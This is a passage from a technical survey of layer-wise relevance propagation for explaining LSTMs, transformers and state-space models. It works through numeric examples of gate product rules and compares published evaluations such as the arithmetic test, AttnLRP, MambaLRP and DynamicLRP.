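The explanation depends on the gate's value even though the formula ignores it. When LRP divides the relevance of the cell state, the new content receives a share proportional to $i_t s_t$, so a nearly closed gate leaves little relevance for the signal it multiplies. In effect, LRP holds the gates at their forward-pass values and treats them as weights that differ from step to step.

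### A worked example

This example uses an LSTM with a single unit and a sequence of two numbers, $x_1 = 1.1$ and $x_2 = -0.63$. The signal is $s_t = \tanh(x_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1})$, the initial state is zero, and the final score is ten times the last output. The gates have their own weights, but the backward pass needs only the gates' values. Numbers below are rounded to two decimals.

| Quantity | Step 1 | Step 2 |
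|---|---|---|
| Total inside the signal | 1.10 | −0.63 + 0.21 = −0.42 |
| Signal | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Input gate | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Forget gate | no effect | 0.80 |
| Cell state | 0.75 · 0.80 = 0.60 | 0.80 · 0.60 + 0.40 · (−0.40) = 0.32 |
| Output gate | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Output | 0.78 · tanh(0.60) = 0.42 | 0.65 · tanh(0.32) = 0.20 |

The score is $10 \cdot 0.20 = 2$. The backward pass uses the proportional rule for sums and signal-take-all for products:

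1. The output $h_2$ starts with a relevance of 2. The output gate gets none of it, so all 2 units go to the cell state $c_2$.
2. The cell state of 0.32 is the sum of 0.48 from memory and −0.16 from new content. Memory gets $\tfrac{0.48}{0.32} \cdot 2 = 3$ and new content gets $\tfrac{-0.16}{0.32} \cdot 2 = -1$.
3. The forget gate and the input gate get nothing, so the 3 goes to $c_1$ and the −1 to $s_2$.
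4. The total of −0.42 inside $s_2$ came from −0.63 and 0.21. The input $x_2$ therefore gets $\tfrac{-0.63}{-0.42} \cdot (-1) = -1.5$, and the earlier output $h_1$ gets $\tfrac{0.21}{-0.42} \cdot (-1) = 0.5$.
5. The 0.5 passes from $h_1$ to $c_1$, which now has 3.5.
6. Everything in $c_1$ came from $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 3.5.

The two inputs have relevance scores of 3.5 and −1.5, which add up to 2. The first input gets 3 units for staying in memory and 0.5 for weakening the negative signal at the second step.

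At every later step, a forget gate scales an input's contribution to the cell state, and the input's relevance shrinks by the same factor. With forget gates of 0.9, the combined factor after 20 steps is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. The earliest words of a long text may therefore get almost no relevance through the cell state, which is accurate if the cell state no longer retains their contribution.

### Other ways to divide a product

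Researchers have also tried rules that give the gate a share of the relevance. One splits the relevance equally between gate and signal. Another, which Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues used for machine translation, divides it in proportion to their values, and a third uses their absolute values instead. The table applies all four rules to two products from the worked example. The first is the final output, with a gate of 0.65, a signal of 0.31 (the $\tanh$ of the cell state) and a relevance of 2. The second is the new content at step 2, with a gate of 0.40, a signal of −0.40 and a relevance of −1.

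| Rule | Output gate | Its signal | Input gate | Its signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Proportional to value | 1.35 | 0.65 | undefined | undefined |
| Proportional to absolute value | 1.35 | 0.65 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The proportional rule fails on the second product because gate and signal add up to zero. A stabiliser in the denominator prevents the division by zero, but in the 2019 comparison Arras and colleagues had to set it to 0.2 for this rule, compared with 0.001 for the others. The proportional rules also have a conceptual problem, because the network never adds a gate to a signal, so their relative size indicates little about their roles. With a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 0.1, the gate would get 90% of the relevance just because it is open.

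### The Taylor argument

The 2017 paper justified signal-take-all by intuition. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, derived it from deep Taylor decomposition. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the totals inside the gate and the signal. The derivation assumes that the relevance of the product behaves like

$$\hat{R}(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c,$$

with $c$ constant. A Taylor expansion needs a reference point where this function is zero. The factor $\sigma(z_g)$ is always positive, so every such point has $\tilde{z}_s = 0$, and the nearest one leaves the gate where it is: $(z_g, 0)$. The two first-order terms at that point are

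$$R_g = \sigma'(z_g)\,\tanh(0)\,c \cdot (z_g - z_g) = 0, \qquad R_s = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh'(0)\,c \cdot z_s = \sigma(z_g)\, z_s\, c.$$

The gate's term would be zero at any other permitted reference point too, because $\tanh(0) = 0$. The signal's term is inexact, because it contains $z_s$ where the function has $\tanh(z_s)$. In the worked example, the difference is 38% at the first step, where $z_s$ is 1.10, and 5% at the second, where it is −0.42. The rule avoids this discrepancy by passing on $R_p$ unchanged. The derivation is exact only if the LSTM uses a rectifier or no function in place of $\tanh$.

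The argument also depends on the shape of the two functions, because if the signal came from a $\sigma$ as well, the product would never reach zero and the derivation would not apply. A later section covers the dispute over whether such derivations can justify a rule at all.

They do make explicit that signal-take-all compares the cell with one whose gate is equally open but has no signal to let through, rather than with one whose gate is closed.

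### When the gate carries the information

In the 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues use a simple game to show what this comparison can miss. An agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a moneybag and coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag count, and the reward arrives at the end. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of moves and events, then used LRP to find the events responsible.

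With signal-take-all, the coins got relevance and the moneybag got none. The network had stored that the agent had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a unit that counted coins, so the moneybag affected the prediction only through a gate. With the equal split or the proportional rule, the moneybag and the moves that led to it did get relevance. A little relevance stayed in the gate at the first step.

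Suppose a coin produces a signal of 1, and the gate is 0.9 with the moneybag and 0 without it, so the product with both present is 0.9. Signal-take-all assigns all of it to the coin, although removing the moneybag would also reduce the product to zero. Shapley values would assign 0.45 to each, as would the equal split.

Arras and colleagues defended the rule in their 2017 paper by arguing that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined how much relevance the product would later receive. The 2019 chapter adds that gates are meant to control the flow of information without being information themselves. These arguments explain why an open gate leads to more relevance for the signal, but they do not help a user who wants to know which input opened the gate. The chapter also acknowledges that nothing in training forces an LSTM to keep information out of its gates.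 On the arithmetic test described below, signal-take-all did worse as the researchers added memory cells, which suggested to them that the gates had begun to store the numbers too. They propose using another product rule in such cases, or changing the LSTM.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) treat the gates differently in *Beyond Word Importance*. Their method, contextual decomposition, scores a chosen word or phrase by splitting each LSTM state into a part that comes from that word or phrase alone and a part that involves anything else. It works forwards through the sentence and leaves the trained model unchanged.

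The method first writes each gate and signal as a sum of contributions from the current word, the earlier state and the bias. Because $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ are nonlinear, it adds the terms in every order and averages the change each one causes, much as Shapley values do. A gate times a signal is then a product of two sums, which the method multiplies out. It assigns the terms that combine the phrase with itself or with a bias to the phrase, and those that combine it with other words to the remainder.

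For example, suppose a gate value of 0.8 is the sum of 0.5 from the bias, 0.1 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words, and a signal of 0.5 is the sum of 0.6 from the phrase and −0.1 from other words. Their product is 0.40. Contextual decomposition assigns $(0.5 + 0.1) \cdot 0.6 = 0.36$ to the phrase and the remaining 0.04 to everything else. Signal-take-all would assign $0.8 \cdot 0.6 = 0.48$ to the phrase and −0.08 to the other words. The difference of 0.12 between the phrase's two scores is the effect of other words opening the gate for the phrase's signal.

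Murdoch and colleagues kept the output gate whole, as signal-take-all does, because splitting it did not improve their results. Their method is slower than LRP because it needs a separate forward pass for every word or phrase, while LRP scores all the words in one forward and one backward pass.

### An arithmetic test with known answers

Arras and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on a task simple enough to have a correct explanation. The network receives a sequence of numbers, two of which appear in a separate input slot. Depending on the version of the task, it must add those two or subtract the second from the first, and ignore the rest. An LSTM with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters can learn this almost perfectly. They trained 50 networks for each version on sequences of 4 to 10 numbers, then explained the networks' outputs on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 numbers.

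On the addition task, gradient × input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and signal-take-all produced relevance scores whose correlations with the two numbers were above 0.999. The three rules that give gates a share of the relevance failed, and the best of them, the equal split, reached correlations of only 0.29 and 0.51.

Subtraction is harder because the network must keep track of which number came first. A correct explanation has a correlation of 1 with the first number and −1 with the second, and assigns no relevance to the others.

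| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional to value | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |
| LRP, proportional to absolute value | 0.012 | −0.230 | 15.1% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
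| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

Occlusion probably fails because the network was never trained on sequences with one of the two numbers missing, so its output on them is unreliable. The researchers suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are too close to 0 or 1 for the linear approximation to be accurate.

They describe the test as necessary but not sufficient. A method that fails on one memory cell is unlikely to be trustworthy on a large network. The test also somewhat favours signal-take-all, because its correct answer credits the values of the two numbers but not their order, which is the kind of information gates handle. The rules would have ranked differently on a version of the moneybag game.

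### Deleting words from film reviews

Both papers also report feature-removal tests on an LSTM that an earlier team had trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The model processes each sentence in both directions and assigns it one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy on whole sentences was 46.3% with all five classes and 82.9% with only positive and negative.

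In 2017, Arras and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis by deleting up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences that had at least ten words. Deleting the words with the highest LRP relevance reduced accuracy fastest in sentences the model had classified correctly. In misclassified sentences, deleting the words with the lowest LRP relevance for the true class raised accuracy most. On these sentences, sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion, as it had on the newsgroup networks.

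LRP also gave a better word list for the class "very positive". The top ten words by sensitivity included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", though also "wall" and "screen".

Arras and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with more methods and up to three deletions per sentence. The scores below are average changes in accuracy, scaled so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion based on class probabilities scores 100.

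| Method | Correct sentences, supporting words deleted first | Misclassified sentences, opposing words deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, class probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional to value | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |
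| LRP, proportional to absolute value | −1 | −1 |

Signal-take-all performs nearly as well as occlusion on supporting words with much less computation, even though this kind of test favours occlusion. It also outperforms gradient × input. The two methods can coincide on rectifier networks, but this result shows that they differ when a network contains products and $\tanh$.

A third experiment used relevance scores to build a vector for each sentence, much like the summary vectors for newsgroup posts. In a two-dimensional plot, the LRP vectors separated the five classes most clearly. This evidence has the same weakness as the explanatory power index, because the scores depended on a class label, here the true one.

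### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Deleting words produces broken sentences. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) presents two tests that avoid this.

For the first, they shuffled the sentences of a test set and joined them into documents of ten sentences, so one document might contain sentences about space flight, medicine and cars. A network classified each document. If it chose "medicine", the word with the highest relevance should come from a post about medicine. They used newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews; the reviews had only two classes.

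In the second test, an LSTM reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb agrees with "link", not with the nearer noun "editor". When the LSTM predicts correctly, the subject should be the most relevant word.

The table shows how often each method's top word met the criterion on the LSTMs. The LRP version treats gates as weights, so the signal receives all the relevance and the gate receives none (the "signal-take-all" rule).

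| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion of single words | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
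| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

DeepLIFT is related to LRP and measures each activation against its value for a baseline input. Cell decomposition, a forerunner of contextual decomposition, tracks how much of each step's memory remains at the end. LIMSSE, the researchers' own version of LIME, samples short stretches of text instead of single words. It did best on the newsgroup task, but on the grammar task it did only about as well as always choosing the word before the verb, which scored 0.66. Its samples are at most six words long, so they often miss the link between a subject and a distant verb.

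LRP did well on all three tests, and on the other gated networks in the study. Poerner and colleagues concluded that LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods, but cautioned against reading the absolute numbers too closely. For example, a positive review may contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural although it is not a noun.

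The comparison used a set of newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words. On the LSTM, LRP's top-ranked word was one of the marked words 74% of the time, compared with 14% for gradient × input. But agreement with a person is a doubtful standard, because a model can rely on words that a person would not mark. The surname "Kolstad" appeared 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in the electronics group. In one post, LRP applied to a convolutional network marked the name as evidence for electronics, but the human annotator did not mark it. Like "henry" in the space group, the name may well have been a word the model used.

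### What the scores showed about negation

Unlike a bag-of-words model, an LSTM can learn that "not" reverses the word after it, and relevance scores give some idea of how well it has learned this. In 2017, Arras and colleagues observed that the sign of a negation's relevance score depended on its context. In explanations of the class "very negative", "n't" counted against the class when followed by "waste" and in favour of it when followed by "funny".

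In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues measured this by building phrases from words whose sentiment the model recognised clearly and averaging the relevance for the predicted class.

| Type of phrase | Predicted class | Negation | Intensifier | Sentiment word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | 2.5 | – | −1.4 |
| "very good" | very positive | – | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| "very bad" | very negative | – | 0.8 | 4.3 |
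| "not very good" | negative | 2.74 | −0.34 | −2.00 |

In "not good", "not" supports the negative class and "good" opposes it. Since signal-take-all sends no relevance through the gates, the score of 2.5 for "not" must have come through signals. Any effect "not" had by opening or closing a gate is hidden in the score of "good".

These averages describe only the cases where the model got the negation right. Of the phrases that negated a positive word, it classified 60% as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. The researchers then kept only the five negations that worked most reliably. The model did far worse on phrases that negated a negative word, classifying 1% as neutral, 81% as negative and 18% as very negative. It had in effect not learned that "not bad" is milder than "bad". This helps explain its mistake on "it never fails to engage us", where "fails" got high relevance for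 a negative class and "never" had almost no effect.

Contextual decomposition can directly measure the interaction between a negation and the words it negates. Murdoch and colleagues took the score of a whole phrase, such as "isn't a bad film", and subtracted the scores of the negation and the negated words. The remainder clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative. This result does not contradict the other study, because Murdoch and colleagues used a different LSTM, which classified reviews as positive or negative with 87.2% accuracy.

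They also found that their method scored "favorite" as positive in "used to be my favorite", whereas occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients scored it as neutral or negative. Which score is better depends on whether one wants to know what a phrase contributes by itself, which contextual decomposition isolates, or what each word contributes within the whole sentence, where a positive word may support a negative prediction. A method such as LRP scores the latter.

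### LSTMs designed for explanation

Another approach is to change the network so that relevance has fewer ways to go wrong. The 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues proposes an LSTM whose memory can only grow:

- The forget gate stays at 1, so early inputs do not fade.
- The signal is always positive, which prevents large positive and negative contributions from cancelling as the 3 and −1 did in the worked example.
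- The signal depends only on the current input, and the gates only on earlier outputs. An input can then enter the memory by one route only.
- The memory starts at zero, and negative biases on the signal and the input gate keep it from filling up when nothing important happens.

A stricter version also removes the output gate. In a standard LSTM, a later input can hide or erase an earlier contribution by closing a gate. Without forget and output gates, an event's contribution is settled when the event happens. The moneybag experiment used this version and shows that one must still choose a product rule, since the input gate remains. The simplest version has no gates.

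These changes restrict what the network can compute. The chapter argues that the network could still solve many of the same problems, perhaps with more memory cells, but leaves a systematic test to future work.

A problem in reinforcement learning motivated the redesign. An agent learns from rewards, but if a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, the agent has trouble identifying that action. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains an LSTM to predict the total reward of a completed episode, then divides the prediction among the steps and gives each step its share as an immediate reward.

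Conservation is useful here because the best strategy stays the same if the redistributed rewards add up to the original total, even though a poor explanation can slow learning. RUDDER adds a correction at the end of the episode to make up for prediction errors.

The researchers considered dividing the prediction using LRP, integrated gradients, or the change in the prediction from one step to the next. They preferred the last method and used it in their experiments, because the other two use information from later in the episode, which can make the rewards very variable. RUDDER learned faster on average than a standard method in 32 of 52 Atari games, but this is evidence for redistributing rewards, not for LRP.

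### Shortcuts in applied work

Engineers now use LSTMs inside larger systems, and some explanations of those systems don't address how to pass relevance through the gates. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2025) predicts how long a machine's bearings will last from vibration recordings. Convolutional layers process the recordings, three LSTM layers track wear over time, and an attention layer and linear layers produce the estimate.

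The paper presents an LRP method for the whole system but calls a full backward pass through the LSTM beyond its scope. Instead, it splits the relevance of each LSTM unit $h$ among the input features $i$ by the size of the weights:

$$R_i = \sum_h \frac{|w_{i,h}|}{\sum_{i'} |w_{i',h}|}\, R_h.$$

The paper labels this LRP-0, but the proportional rule of that name multiplies each weight by its input activation. Without activations, the split inside the LSTM is the same for every recording. A feature whose value is zero can get a large share of the relevance, and a feature that lowered the estimate gets the same sign as one that raised it.

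The formula also has no gates, cell state or connection between time steps. In the worked example, where all the relevance starts at the second step, it would give 2 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$. The full rule gives −1.5 and 3.5. Both pairs add up to the score, so a conservation check would not reveal the difference.

The difference matters for a bearing because wear builds up over time. An engineer may want to know whether a short life estimate comes from the latest vibrations or from damage that appeared weeks earlier. A split by weight size cannot show which, even though the system uses an LSTM to track such changes.

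## Attention, state-space models and automatic assignment of rules

Attention-based models have no LSTM gates, but they still multiply signals together. A transformer, the standard network of this kind, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes three vectors for each: a query, a key and a value. To update token $j$, it compares the token's query $q_j$ with every key $k_i$, turns the resulting scores into weights, and uses the weights to add up the values $v_i$:

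$$e_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{\exp(e_{ji})}{\sum_{i'} \exp(e_{ji'})}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, v_i.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The middle step, the softmax, makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. Each weight then multiplies a value, much as an LSTM gate multiplies a signal.

Suppose a token attends to two others, with scores of 1.10 and 0 and scalar values of 4 and −2. The attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is $0.75 \cdot 4 + 0.25 \cdot (-2) = 2.5$. Gradient × input assigns 2.5 to the values, 1.24 to the keys and 1.24 to the query, for a total of almost 5. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces the excess to the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors. The covariance is rarely zero because the model computes the scores from those same vectors.

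### Treating attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights at their forward-pass values. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, and the proportional rule applies to each number in the value vectors:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{A_{ji}\, v_i}{o_j}\, R_j.$$

In the example, the values receive relevance scores of 3 and −0.5, and the query and keys receive none. Ali and colleagues cite the LSTM gate rule as a precedent, and their rule has the same limitation. If a word matters only because it directs attention to another word, the other word receives all the relevance.

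Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations leaves the result unchanged, so the slope in that direction is zero and gradient × input loses nearly all the relevance. For example, activations of 5 and 1 become 1 and −1. If the score is three times the first normalised value, it equals 3, yet gradient × input gives both activations zero. Ali and colleagues also treat the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the layer linear, and the activations then receive relevances of 3.75 and −0.75.

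Both changes take little code. A programmer marks the weights and standard deviations as constants, then runs gradient × input. On film reviews, tweets, images and molecules, the method outperformed plain gradient × input and several attention-based scores in most tests. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. Comparisons with those versions may understate how well the constant-attention rule can work.

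### Splitting relevance between weights and values

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that stopping relevance at the softmax does not solve the problem of explaining a non-linear operation. They split the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\, R_{jp}, \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\, R_{jp},$$

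where $p$ runs over the numbers in a value vector, and $V$ and $O$ collect the values and outputs of all tokens.

The relevance of the weights must then pass through the softmax to the scores. A Taylor expansion at the actual input gives, for one row of weights,

$$R(e_i) = e_i \Big( R(A_i) - A_i \sum_{i'} R(A_{i'}) \Big).$$

This rule does not conserve relevance among the scores. When all scores are zero, the softmax still gives each of the $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$, which Achtibat and colleagues treat as a hidden bias that absorbs some of the relevance. They found that most rules that force conservation in the softmax can become numerically unstable.

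| Rule | Value 4 | Value −2 | Score 1.10 | Score 0 | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.63 |

AttnLRP can therefore credit a word that influences attention. But its softmax rule multiplies by the raw score, and a score of zero has no special meaning in a softmax. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights and the output unchanged, yet the scores' shares change from 0.62 and 0 to 1.18 and −0.56.

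The method also assigns relevance to units inside the network, and an experimenter can check these scores by changing the units. A language model completed the prompt "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". Achtibat and colleagues used relevance to find a unit associated with cold, disabled it, and activated other units to change the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

In 2024, AttnLRP outperformed the other methods tested on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, which process images as a sequence of patches. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, have since applied it to newer models that answer questions about images and sound, including Qwen2.5-VL and MiniCPM-o 4.5. Wrong answers often coincided with low relevance for the image or audio tokens, so the researchers adjusted the keys and values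 at each step to shift relevance towards those tokens. On Qwen2.5-VL, this reduced the share of sentences mentioning an object that was not in the picture from 25.6% to 21.2%. The result shows that relevance is useful for steering a model, but not that every token's share of relevance is correct.

### MambaLRP

*Mamba* (2023) introduced a recurrent alternative to attention, the selective state-space model. Its cost grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, whereas the cost of attention grows with the square of the length. At each step it computes

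$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Older state-space models used the same matrices $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ at every step. Mamba computes them from the current input, so the input determines what the state $h_t$ keeps and what it leaves out. The matrices do much the same job as an LSTM's gates.

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started with gradient × input, compared the relevance entering and leaving each component, and found that three components did not conserve it.

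| Component | Cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ | The slope of $\sigma$ adds relevance | Treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant |
| State-space step | The matrices also depend on the input | Treat the matrices as constants |
| Gate that multiplies the step's output | Both factors get the full relevance | Treat half of the product as a constant |

For an input of 2, for example, the SiLU returns 1.76, but gradient × input assigns 2.18 to the input. With $\sigma(x)$ held constant, gradient × input assigns it 1.76.

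The change to the gate amounts to splitting relevance equally between the two factors. The researchers also tried holding one factor constant, as signal-take-all does, but the equal split worked better. On the LSTM arithmetic test, by contrast, signal-take-all had succeeded and the equal split had failed. One possible reason for the difference is that an LSTM gate stays between 0 and 1, whereas Mamba's gate comes from a SiLU, which has no upper limit and can carry content of its own.

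With these changes, the relevance scores for a Mamba language model and a Mamba image model added up to approximately the model's output, and biases accounted for the remaining gap. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also reported more faithful explanations than gradient × input, integrated gradients, two attention-based methods and a version of LRP without the new rules produced. They tested the methods on four text datasets and ImageNet.

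### Rules for basic operations

MambaLRP required an analysis of each component of the new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to avoid this by assigning rules to basic operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications, instead of whole layers. Their program, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations. It uses the computation graph, in which the software library PyTorch records every operation in a forward pass to calculate gradients.

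The graph stores only the values that gradients require. The slope of $a + b$ is 1 with respect to both $a$ and $b$, so PyTorch doesn't need to keep either number, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance of their sum. DynamicLRP handles this with a promise, a placeholder that holds the relevance until the program has recovered the missing values. An explanation takes three passes:

1. **Forward pass.** The model computes its output, and PyTorch records the graph.
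2. **Annotation pass.** The program lists each operation's neighbours and works out an order for visiting them. It calculates no activations or relevance scores.
3. **Backward pass.** The program starts at the output and applies each operation's rule once all the relevance for that operation has arrived. If an input value is missing, it creates a promise and searches further back for an operation whose result it can recover, noting the operations it passes. It reruns these operations from the recovered result to rebuild the missing value. Then it divides the waiting relevance and sends the shares back along the same path.

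A skip connection, which carries a signal past several layers, can leave two parts of the graph waiting for each other. The program then looks ahead for the missing values without yet propagating the relevance. The search paths do not overlap, so the running time scales like that of an ordinary backward pass.

The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama 3.2, Qwen3, the speech model Whisper and Mamba. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were of a single type in Mamba. Coverage means only that a rule exists for an operation, so Lee and Millan Arias tested the quality of the explanations separately, on four older models that did not include Mamba.

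An evaluation on a vision transformer removed image patches from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area indicates a better explanation.

| Method | Area between curves | Explanations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | not measured | over 12 GB |
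| SHAP, gradient version | 0.07 | 3.3 | 8.6 GB |
| Gradient × input | −0.003 | 59.9 | 2.1 GB |
| Random order | −0.02 | – | – |

In the test that ended in a tie with AttnLRP, the researchers set the rules by hand to imitate AttnLRP, so the tie is not evidence for automatic rules. They also sent no relevance through the softmax, which brings this version close to the constant-attention rule. On the convolutional network VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit, an established LRP library, scored 1.69. DynamicLRP was slower there and used more memory.

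The evaluation also covered two language models that answer questions by finding the answer in a passage. The token with the highest relevance was part of the correct answer for 93.7% of the questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. It was part of the model's own answer for 97.5% and 98.6%, respectively. This is a lenient test, because an explanation can pass by marking the answer itself without identifying the words that led the model to it.

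### Relevance as a sum over paths

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, express existing LRP methods in a common notation. Their basic unit is a walk, a path through the network that includes one unit from each layer. Write $R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l)$ for the fraction of unit $n_l$'s relevance that goes to unit $n_{l-1}$ in the layer below. The relevance of a walk is the product of these fractions and the output unit's share:

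$$R(n_0, \dots, n_L) = R(n_L) \prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l).$$

The relevance of all walks adds up to 1. In the ReLU network from the first worked example, which had a score of 5, the proportional rule gives four walks:

| Walk | Fractions | Relevance | Times the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ through $h_1$ | 1.5 · 1.6 | 2.4 | 12 |
| $x_2$ through $h_1$ | −0.5 · 1.6 | −0.8 | −4 |
| $x_1$ through $h_2$ | 0.67 · (−0.6) | −0.4 | −2 |
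| $x_2$ through $h_2$ | 0.33 · (−0.6) | −0.2 | −1 |

The walks from $x_1$ sum to its usual relevance score, $12 - 2 = 10$. Summing the walks through two chosen hidden units measures their joint contribution. On a small digit classifier, this joint score had a correlation of 0.95 with the joint effect that the researchers measured by removing the units separately and together, compared with 0.46 for the sum of the units' separate relevance scores.

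The definition requires a strictly layered network, with all inputs in the first layer and no skip connections. Xiong and colleagues convert other networks by unrolling loops and copying values unchanged through the layers they would otherwise skip. The conversion is used only for the explanation and does not change the model's computation.

In a related study of networks that process time-stamped events, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) apply the conversion to an LSTM. Each time step becomes a block of three layers:

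- The bottom layer computes the gates and the signal and copies the old cell state.
- The middle layer computes the new cell state and copies the output gate.
- The top layer computes the output and copies the new cell state.

Inputs for later steps pass through the block unchanged. In the two-step LSTM example, which had a score of 2, the walks from $x_1$ have a combined relevance of 1.5 through the memory and 0.25 through the second signal, and the walks from $x_2$ have a combined relevance of −0.75. These values add up to 1, and multiplying each by the score gives the 3, 0.5 and −1.5 found earlier.

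The same study tested the method on a simulated epidemic among 500 people. In one example, the 20 contacts the method scored as most relevant included every link in the most likely chain of infection. Methods that ignored the network's recurrent memory found at most the last few links.

### What automation leaves undecided

Neither approach determines how to divide a product's relevance between its factors. The normalized relevance measure has an adjustable coefficient for each factor, and signal-take-all sets the gate's coefficient to 0 and the signal's to 1. A planned tool would automate part of the conversion, but the user would still specify the propagation rules.

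MambaLRP uses different rules for the products inside the state-space step and the product at the output gate. In a computation graph, though, a multiplication by a gate can look the same as any other multiplication. A program that assigns one rule to all multiplications will treat these products alike unless someone overrides the assignment.

Even addition allows more than one rule for dividing relevance. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute values of its terms. In the LSTM example, the proportional rule split the cell state's relevance of 2 into 3 for memory and −1 for new content. The absolute-value rule would give 1.5 and 0.5, so the new content would appear to raise the score even though it lowered it.

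Automation also cannot supply the layers and the score that many clustering models and anomaly detectors lack. Someone must first rewrite those models.

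## What has to be settled before an unsupervised model can be explained

Unsupervised models learn from data without labels, and many do not produce a score that LRP can start from. An anomaly detector may only rank points from most to least typical, and a clustering algorithm such as k-means gives each point only a cluster number.

Many other unsupervised models output a list of numbers, none of which has a meaning of its own (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022, *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*). Without labels, it is unclear which number to explain.

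The user therefore has to choose a score, something to compare the point with, the units of the explanation and a way to check it. *Explaining the Predictions of Unsupervised Learning Models* (Montavon, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2022) reviews one set of choices for two common models, kernel density estimation and k-means.

### A score that grows with the evidence

Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every training point $u_k$ and averages the heights of the bumps at a new point $x$:

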